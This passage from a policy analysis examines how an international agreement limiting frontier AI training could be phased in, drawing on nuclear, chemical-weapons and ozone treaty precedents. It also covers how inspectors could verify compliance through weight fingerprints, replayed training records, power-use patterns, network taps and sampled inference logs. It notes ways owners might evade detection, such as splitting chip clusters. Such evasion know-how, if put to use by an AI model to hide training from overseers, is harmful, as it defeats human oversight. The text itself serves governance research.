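Drafters can phase in the rules by party, facility or duty. Countries with no frontier developer might have years longer to comply than the United States and China. Inspectors might start with the largest data centres and reach the smaller ones later. The developer of an old model might have to register it at once, stop retraining it after six months, stop using it for AI research after a year and withdraw it after five years.

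Each phase needs a trigger. A calendar date is the simplest because nobody has to judge whether it has arrived, but it may arrive before the inspectors are ready. A phase can also start when enough countries have joined. This keeps early members from limiting themselves alone, but it lets outsiders hold up everybody else. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

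Other triggers depend on somebody's judgement, such as whether an inspection method works or, as in OpenAI's proposal for successive limits, whether it is safe to go further. A party that dislikes the next phase can then delay it by repeatedly finding fault with the method or the evidence. Combining triggers reduces this problem. For example, inspection of small clusters could start on a fixed date unless A and B both agree to postpone it. Neither could then stall it alone, whereas either could stall it indefinitely if it started only once both agreed that the method worked.

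### Why it matters who stops first

Suppose again that A is six months ahead of B. Assume that both developers improve their models at the same steady pace until the rules stop them, that stopping ends all progress, and that neither learns anything from the other. If A stops after *a* months and B after *b* months, A's final lead is 6 + *a* − *b* months of progress.

| When A stops | When B stops | A's final lead |
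|---|---|---|
| after 12 months | at once | 18 months |
| at once | at once | 6 months |
| at once | after 3 months | 3 months |
| at once | after 6 months | none |
| at once | after 12 months | none; B leads by 6 months |

If A is six months ahead of B and both stop together, the gap stays at six months. A schedule that gives A one extra year triples the gap to 18 months. If A stops first, B catches up in six months and then moves ahead.

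These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If A used its existing models to double its pace of research, it would make 24 months of progress in the extra year and lead by 30 months. If A kept to the normal pace but the rules let B keep improving old models at a quarter of that pace, B would make three months of progress and A would lead by 15 months. B could also narrow the gap by reading A's published research or training on answers from A's models.

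Stopping at the same time looks fair to A, but it keeps B behind for as long as the limits last. Letting B train for three more months would halve A's lead, but A, having already stopped, would have to trust B to stop on schedule. Whoever stops first takes this risk, so each side will want the other to go first.

### The dispute over the order in 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal drew up a plan for an international authority that would own every dangerous atomic plant and all the material for bombs.

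The consultants wanted to leave the stages of the handover to later negotiation. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, and that they added a section on the transition only because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet side stronger.

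*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as published by Atomic Archive, includes a section the consultants added that puts control of the world's uranium and thorium first. Other countries would therefore have to open their territory to geological surveys early. The existing bomb plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would have the advantage if the plan broke down at any point. The consultants acknowledged that the plan might end the American monopoly somewhat sooner, but they expected it to end within five to twenty years anyway. They left the dates for handing over plants and bombs to the negotiators.

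Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American proposal to a UN commission on 14 June. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working and the parties had agreed on punishments. Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishing violators. He argued that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb.

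Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and a system of supervision would follow. Meanwhile, one of two new committees would consider how to exchange scientific information, including industrial methods, according to a cable titled *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs, and possibly share its secrets, before anyone had agreed how to inspect the Soviet Union.

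Baruch's order matches the top row of the table, except that it sets no date for A to stop. He proposed that the authority's charter fix the stages or a way of moving between them, but he did not say who would certify that controls were working. The Soviet Union could expect to lose a vote on that question. In December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A later critic, in a record of the UN debates held by the National Library of New Zealand, complained that the plan "postponed everything essential".

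In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a control system take effect at the same time. This partly met the American objection to the order the Soviets had originally proposed, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do. The Soviet Union would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants, which most of the commission considered too weak. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. The American stockpile had meanwhile grown from about nine bombs to about 170.

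A better schedule might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the American proposal as a way to preserve a monopoly. The proposal made this charge easy to believe, which gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse. If B has already decided to race, a schedule that lets A stop last will also give B a respectable reason to refuse.

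### The six stages in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China take each step together, so neither would have to go first. An appendix to their draft outlines six stages, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments do | What changes for existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | issue a joint declaration and begin research on inspection | limited declarations about chips and other hardware |
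| 2 | set up secure channels and give notice of major training runs | yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and on data centres |
| 3 | negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used | trial checks |
| 4 | put the full agreement into force | limits on training, and monitoring of chip clusters |
| 5 | work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe | limits continue |
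| 6 | develop superintelligence using the solutions | not specified |

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would belong to the second stage of this scheme, although neither government has adopted the scheme. The early stages require little of either government and would give each a better idea of what the other has. Their weakness is that no date or other trigger starts the next stage. A developer could keep training through the first three stages, and every model it finished before the fourth would count as an old model.

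### Deadlines for finding the chips

Under the treaty text, each country would have 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary and submit a register. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that the largest sites could have less time. Owners might have ten days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Another appendix sets out a faster schedule. The table compares its deadlines with the time each size of cluster would need for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, on the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

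| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

If the owner of any but the very largest clusters started a forbidden run on the first day, they would usually have to register the cluster shortly before the run could finish. The ban on such runs would apply to everyone from the start, and only the search for chips would be gradual. But the schedule gives owners of the smallest clusters two years, while the treaty text gives them 120 days. A final draft would need to use one or the other.

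Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Their buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so by starting there, inspectors would be monitoring most of the chips within days.

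Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach may give governments more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Someone with 10,000 chips could divide them into about a hundred clusters of 99 and claim to have until the second year. The draft forbids splitting clusters for this purpose, and inspectors would go to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Governments would also have begun tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement took effect. Even so, losing even a small share of chips would matter, because 1% of the 20 million or so frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide would be enough for two clusters of 100,000.

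Scher and colleagues compare the approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard for other countries to detect. The treaty also shows the risk of leaving the hard part for later, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years, long after detection had improved.

### The chemical weapons deadlines

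The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, required its members to destroy the stocks they already had. It set deadlines for destroying successive percentages of the most dangerous weapons. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

| Share of stocks destroyed | Deadline in the convention | United States | Russia |
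|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | on time | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 | April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | June 2007 | November 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons more than ten years late, and the United States more than 16. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed extensions only until April 2012, and both countries missed that date too. In 2011, the members voted 101 to one, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue under closer reporting. Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017) records that the American target moved from 2007 to 2012 and then to 2023.

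The convention survived these delays, mainly because inspectors knew where the declared weapons were and watched their destruction, so other members could see the stocks fall each year. The delays also had believable causes. Communities near the American sites objected to burning nerve agents, and Russia was short of money and needed foreign help to build its plants. Concealment did much more damage. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it had declared, but UN and chemical weapons investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. The OPCW, which runs the convention, was careful to refer to declared stockpiles when it announced that the last American weapon had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023).

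Equal percentages also kept the two large stockpiles in proportion while reducing the difference between them, and neither country had to disarm completely while the other waited. If both countries had destroyed 45% of their stockpiles on time, Russia's surplus over the United States would have fallen from about 10,000 tonnes to 5,500.

Percentages would give B less protection if the parties applied them to chips instead of chemical weapons. Destroyed nerve agent can't harm anyone, but an owner that switched off 45% of a data centre could still carry out much the same training runs in about 1.8 times as long. Destroying chemical weapons safely also takes years, whereas an owner can switch off a data centre in a day, so B would have little reason to assume an innocent explanation if A missed a deadline to stop training.

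### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. Under its original terms, industrialised countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989 and halve it by the late 1990s. UNEP's *Article 5* let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person wait ten years longer.

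During the delay, a country could not use more than 0.3 kilograms a head a year. Its cuts would then start from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms a head, whichever was lower, which limited what it could gain by building up production first. The ceiling was still generous. China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986.

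The Soviet Union wanted its unfinished factories to count because its economic plan already provided for them. The protocol let a country add such a plant's output to its 1986 baseline if the plant was under construction or contracted before 16 September 1987, the day governments signed, and national legislation had provided for it before 1987. The owner had to finish the plant by the end of 1990, and the country's total use could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. A training regime could use similar tests for half-built data centres. A permit and a construction contract from before the talks would be hard to fake afterwards, and a fixed completion date would stop an owner from keeping an empty site on the list for years.

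China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they wanted money and access to substitutes. In the 1987 text, the parties promised to help with both but named no sum. They met in London in June 1990 and acknowledged in the preamble in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) that developing countries needed special provision. They also set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

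Countries that stayed outside the protocol also faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later restricted products that contained the chemicals. However, members could keep importing from a country that hadn't joined if they found it in full compliance and it had supplied the data to prove this, according to the text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. A training regime could use the same exception for Taiwan, which would have difficulty joining as a state.

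Developing countries' own limits began in 1999, and by March 2003 the Montreal Protocol had 184 parties, according to the United Nations. Most developing countries ended their use of CFCs by 2010, as they had promised. The parties kept adding chemicals, and the amended text in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) extends to hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had adopted as substitutes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Scientists could detect this cheating by measuring the atmosphere, but they would have no comparable way to detect a secret training run.

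A is unlikely to give B a delay like this. Under the Montreal Protocol, the industrialised countries could let others go last because a few more years of CFC refrigerators in India did not threaten them, and their chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. If B were six months behind A, a ten-year delay would give B the lead for nearly the whole period. The Montreal model suits countries far behind both of them. These countries might get extra time to move small clusters into monitored sites, with a ceiling on their total computing power to stop developers from relocating there.

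### When B can believe a later phase

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, agreed in 1997, also let developing countries wait, but unlike the Montreal Protocol, it set no date for their limits to begin. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. The senators had other worries, especially the cost, but they also could not tell when, or whether, China would have to limit its emissions.

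A party waiting for a promised date also needs a way to respond if the promise is broken. Developing countries obtained one in London, where the Montreal Protocol was amended to recognise that their ability to comply depends on receiving the promised money and technology. If these don't arrive, a country can notify the other parties, which then can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. B could ask for a similar clause, suspending some of its own limits if A's next phase is late. That would penalise A for delaying, but it could also restart the race over a minor dispute.

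Smaller steps reduce what either side can lose. In the worked example, the leader gives up 8 under full coverage. If it accepts all its duties in one step and the follower then breaks its promise, the leader has given up 8 for nothing. If the two sides instead exchange eight steps, with the leader giving up 1 at each, it can stop after the first betrayal and lose only 1. Near the end, however, a party has little left to gain from its partner's next step and more reason to break its word. A lasting benefit that depends on good behaviour, such as access to new chips, would help keep B to its word, but A may control the supply.

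The withdrawal clause also affects how far ahead a country's promises can be trusted. Under the MIRI draft, a country can leave with 12 months' notice. If A's data centres came under the rules only after two years, A could benefit from the agreement for the first year, then give notice and leave before the rules applied to them. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a country that leaves to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country willing to break its promises might ignore this requirement too, but the others would have a year's warning. Long delays are also politically risky because a different American president may be in office when the later phase arrives. Congress could reduce this risk by passing the law for every phase at the beginning.

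### When to lift the limits

A schedule that tightens the rules also needs a way to loosen them, or A might never agree to it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their limits. These include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project.

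Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed names a specific achievement that would end its limits. Most only specify a duration or how a country can leave. He then graded seven approaches on whether they would reflect the real level of risk, whether the parties could check them, how much freedom they would leave to governments, and whether they had worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
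|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Conditions to be written later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

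The grades are Finke's judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, an absence of incidents might be easy to check, but he points out that a lack of harm from old models is weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends limits that last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering catastrophic misuse, damage to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, also left the difficult details for later, but it imposed no binding cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals in the meantime. Finke proposes setting the limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

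An extension under Finke's plan would need agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could apparently end the limits by refusing. The MIRI draft lasts indefinitely, and either the United States or China can veto a lasting change, which gives the more cautious government the final say. A government that doubts the danger would find Finke's plan much easier to sign. Its developers could also spend the final year preparing for the limits to expire, which Finke recognises as a weakness of any fixed term.

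Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. He is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, members would have time to respond before that country's data centre was ready. But B would also have only four months' warning if A decided to leave for other reasons.

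The order matters again when the limits rise. Suppose the parties raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for everyone on the same day, and A has 100,000 H100s available while B has 10,000. At 40% of full speed, A would finish a run at the new limit in 29 days and B in 290, nearly nine months later. The regime could let B start that much earlier, but A would have to accept its rival training a stronger model while A was still bound by the old cap.

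## Checking that exempt models and facilities stay within their exemption

B has little reason to accept special terms for A's systems unless it can tell whether A is keeping to them. Its inspectors would have to check three claims: that an old model existed before the cut-off date, that A hasn't trained it beyond its allowance, and that an exempt data centre isn't being used for banned training. The evidence includes some of A's most valuable secrets, so A will want inspectors to use methods that don't require it to hand over weights, data or code.

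Research on such methods is new. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep detailed records of their training runs. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints on a sample of chips with the records, and rerun parts of the training. They would also track chips from the factory onwards.

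*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work and on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely separate ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle be enough on its own, but the paper concludes that the technical methods need much more development before governments can rely on them.

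### Whether the model existed before the cut-off

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. In a toy example, a model has only four weights: 12, 47, 30 and 85. The computer starts with 12. For each further weight, it multiplies the running total by 7, adds the weight and keeps only the last two digits. The total goes from 12 to 31, then to 47 and finally to 14, so the fingerprint is 14.

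The owner registers the number 14 before the cut-off date and keeps the weights secret. Years later, the owner loads them onto a machine that both sides trust, which repeats the calculation and displays only the result. If someone had changed the third weight from 30 to 31, the machine would display 21. An inspector who knows only the fingerprint can't work out the weights, because a million sets of four weights between 0 and 99 produce 14.

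A real fingerprint has to be much longer, so that nobody can find a second file that matches it. The widely used SHA-256 method has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

A would calculate a fingerprint for every model it wanted to keep and give the list to B and the technical body before the cut-off date. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre where models' fingerprints could later be compared with the list. The parties would build and guard it together, and neither could see the data inside. Fingerprinting is mature and in everyday use, but the neutral data centre is still a proposal.

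A match proves that the file existed when A registered it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how A trained the model or what the model can do, so the register would also need a description of each model. Even harmless changes alter the fingerprint. For instance, developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and an inspector would have to repeat the rounding on the registered file to confirm that A had changed nothing else.

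For an open-weight model, the check is easier, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint from a public copy.

### Whether the model has had too much training

If the fingerprint still matches, A hasn't trained that copy at all. If A has updated the model within its allowance, it has to show how it got from the registered version to the present one.

During the update, A saves the weights at regular intervals and registers a fingerprint of each saved copy. It also keeps the data, code and settings for every interval. The inspector confirms that the starting copy is the registered old model, then picks some intervals at random. A trusted computer repeats the training from the beginning of each chosen interval and compares the result with the copy A saved at the end of that interval. The inspector also calculates the total FLOP used across all intervals, including earlier updates if they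 share the same allowance.

Suppose an update took 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's ceiling, and A divided it into 900 equal intervals. Repeating 30 of them would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in a little over two days on the draft's assumptions. If a tenth of the record were false, 30 random picks would include at least one false interval about 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were false, the chance would be about 26%. The method is therefore much better at finding large violations than small ones.

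Inspectors who repeat a training run have to allow for small differences in the weights, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which these random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record, but researchers have done few such tests. Inspectors can also test whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data it has supposedly just trained on.

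Another check is to make the developer use its training data in a random order that it can't choose. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains, and some of the most important updates are made this way.

How much A has to reveal depends on where the inspector works. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small trusted cluster. B's side would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the result. A would control everything that left the room, so little more than a verdict would get out. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

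The MIRI draft protects A's secrets less, because technical staff would see the training code and data directly and could ask for saved copies of the model. Inspectors couldn't take storage devices away, but the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, so A's training methods could reach B's government.

For either version, the record needs to go back only to the cut-off date, so nobody has to reconstruct the original training run. But the record covers only the training A has declared. To find out whether A has trained another copy, inspectors have to look at what its data centres are doing.

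### Whether an exempt data centre is doing banned training

The operator first declares which chips ran which jobs and when, and inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs. For inference, the rerun can match the original output exactly if the operator records the random settings and uses whole-number arithmetic, so an inspector can confirm that a registered old model produced a given answer.

Inspectors then have to check that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. They compare how long the chips were active, as measured by power meters, with an estimate of how long the declared jobs should have taken. To show how precise this accounting would have to be, the table gives the share of chip time in a 30-day month that a banned run would need if the chips trained at 40% of full speed.

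| Chips at the site (H100s) | Share needed for 10²³ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

An inspector who could account for 95% of the chip time could rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 10,000 chips, but not one of 10²³ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the inspector could rule out neither. Such accuracy would be hard to reach, because jobs use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's maximum speed, according to Baker and colleagues. They designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model.

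Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. During training, many chips compute at the same time, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of events behind noisy readings. The detector worked against many different attempts to hide training. When training runs were long, a statistical test that inspectors can consult at any time caught most of the disguised ones within a day.

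The inspector sees a power curve, which doesn't directly reveal anything about the weights or data. A day's delay in the readings would be acceptable at a site with 10,000 H100s, which would need nearly three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach that total in seven hours, so the readings might arrive only after the run had ended.

Inspectors could learn more from network traffic, but there is a lot of it. Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from a single tap on a server could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints of the traffic instead. Equipment would capture all traffic into and out of a data centre and record a timestamped fingerprint of it. If inspectors later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that its declared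 jobs matched the fingerprinted traffic. The method would not show whether those jobs were legal or whether the owner has undeclared chips elsewhere.

A regime could also limit the links between chips. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference. In an ordinary training step for a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, groups of chips exchange a correction for every weight, or 200 gigabytes. That takes 64 seconds over a 25-gigabit link and four seconds over a 400-gigabit one. In inference, an answer of a few hundred words is only a few kilobytes.

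Inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing any of A's data, and the equipment already exists. But the limit works only as long as training needs fast links. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors would also need other evidence.

### What inspectors on site can add

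Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can also confirm that a data centre that is supposed to be off is using no power, which is probably the easiest check. But they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access at first, because today's remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit.

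Nuclear inspectors have some experience with this kind of work. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through the IAEA's methods one at a time to see what AI inspectors could use.

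Employees are another source of information. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff should regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit wouldn't stand out. They consider whistleblower schemes ready to use, but don't know how well these would work against a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely. There will also be fewer potential witnesses as AI does more of the work.

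### Why running an old model is harder to police

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than using an existing one for dangerous work. A large training run keeps many linked chips busy, repeats the same cycle and produces new weights. Inference consists of a huge number of short jobs, most of them legal, and a banned job may need only a few chips.

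Whether inference is legal or banned often depends on its content. An agent that speeds up a shop's website and one that speeds up training software may use the same amount of power and send similar traffic. To tell them apart, an inspector or a program has to read what the user asked for and what the model did. The distinction matters because old models can now do useful AI research.

Baker and colleagues calculate that storing the necessary logs would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger problem than cost, because the logs could contain medical records or government secrets, and some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. Operators could delete logs after a few days, let large customers store their own, or keep only a random sample. A program in a trusted data centre could then examine the sample and report how many jobs looked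 suspicious.

Small samples would miss rare violations. If one job in 10,000 broke the rules, a random sample of 1,000 would include a violation only about 10% of the time. A sample of 30,000 would raise that to 95%. The program would also have to recognise banned research. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete that monitoring is.

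### Lighter inspection for sensitive sites

The MIRI draft covers military and intelligence data centres but allows different inspection methods for different sites. At the most sensitive ones, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated monitoring, give foreign inspectors less physical access and put those inspectors under tighter security rules. A spy agency's cluster might exceed the 16-chip limit without doing any AI work, and they think governments would accept the agreement more readily if such sites were treated more lightly. They want closer monitoring of data centres that once trained frontier models.

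They also worry that unequal treatment could make the agreement less viable if countries see it as unfair. B would probably demand the same terms for its own sites, as it would with outright exemptions for military sites. Automated monitoring also needs more development than any other part of the arrangement, so for the first few years lighter inspection would mean weaker evidence.

Under the draft, a country can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China could each use its veto on the Executive Council to block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

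Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors never need to go near it. They also want research on containerised data centres, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location. Sites that a regime's first members have already built may be harder to separate from sensitive equipment.

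### How long the methods would take and what they would cost

The published estimates cover different parts of the job and assume that governments make a serious effort.

| Task | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, building and installing monitoring devices outside the chips | perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Checking rules on what data centres compute | not possible today; possible after five years of serious work | Harack and colleagues |
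| Developing chip features that can withstand a capable government | two to five years | Scher and colleagues |
| Fitting such features to existing chips | another one to two years, if inspectors already track the chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Replacing 4 million H100s that have insecure features | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues |

The estimate of several months is for narrow devices and looks optimistic for a whole regime. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain open about the cost and difficulty of installing network equipment at scale. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

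Replacing the chips would be far more expensive. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $600 billion. New chips might not solve the problem either, since security features have a mixed record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024.

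Funding for the research has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Demand for the tools has since grown. According to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, more than 1,000 AI company employees used the July 2026 letter to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. The power and network studies of 2026 support that argument, but a regime that began now would still depend mainly on registers, people on site and intelligence agencies.

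### What each treatment asks of inspectors

Exclusion requires the least checking. Inspectors need a fingerprint to recognise an excluded model or an address to recognise an excluded data centre, but they have no duties to enforce there, so B learns little. Phased coverage requires equally little checking at first, and a delay of several years could give researchers time to finish the monitoring devices. Once the later phases begin, inspectors have as much to check as under full coverage.

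Under joint control, B's staff could work in the data centre and hold part of the key to the weights, so they would see much of what an outside inspector has to infer. But they couldn't tell from a fingerprint whether A had kept another copy.

Grandfathering requires the most checking, because inspectors have to establish the model's age, track every update and monitor how people use it for as long as the special terms last. Drafters could simplify this by forbidding any further training of old models. A matching fingerprint would then be enough to clear a declared copy, and inspectors could spend their time looking for undeclared copies and checking how the old models were being used.
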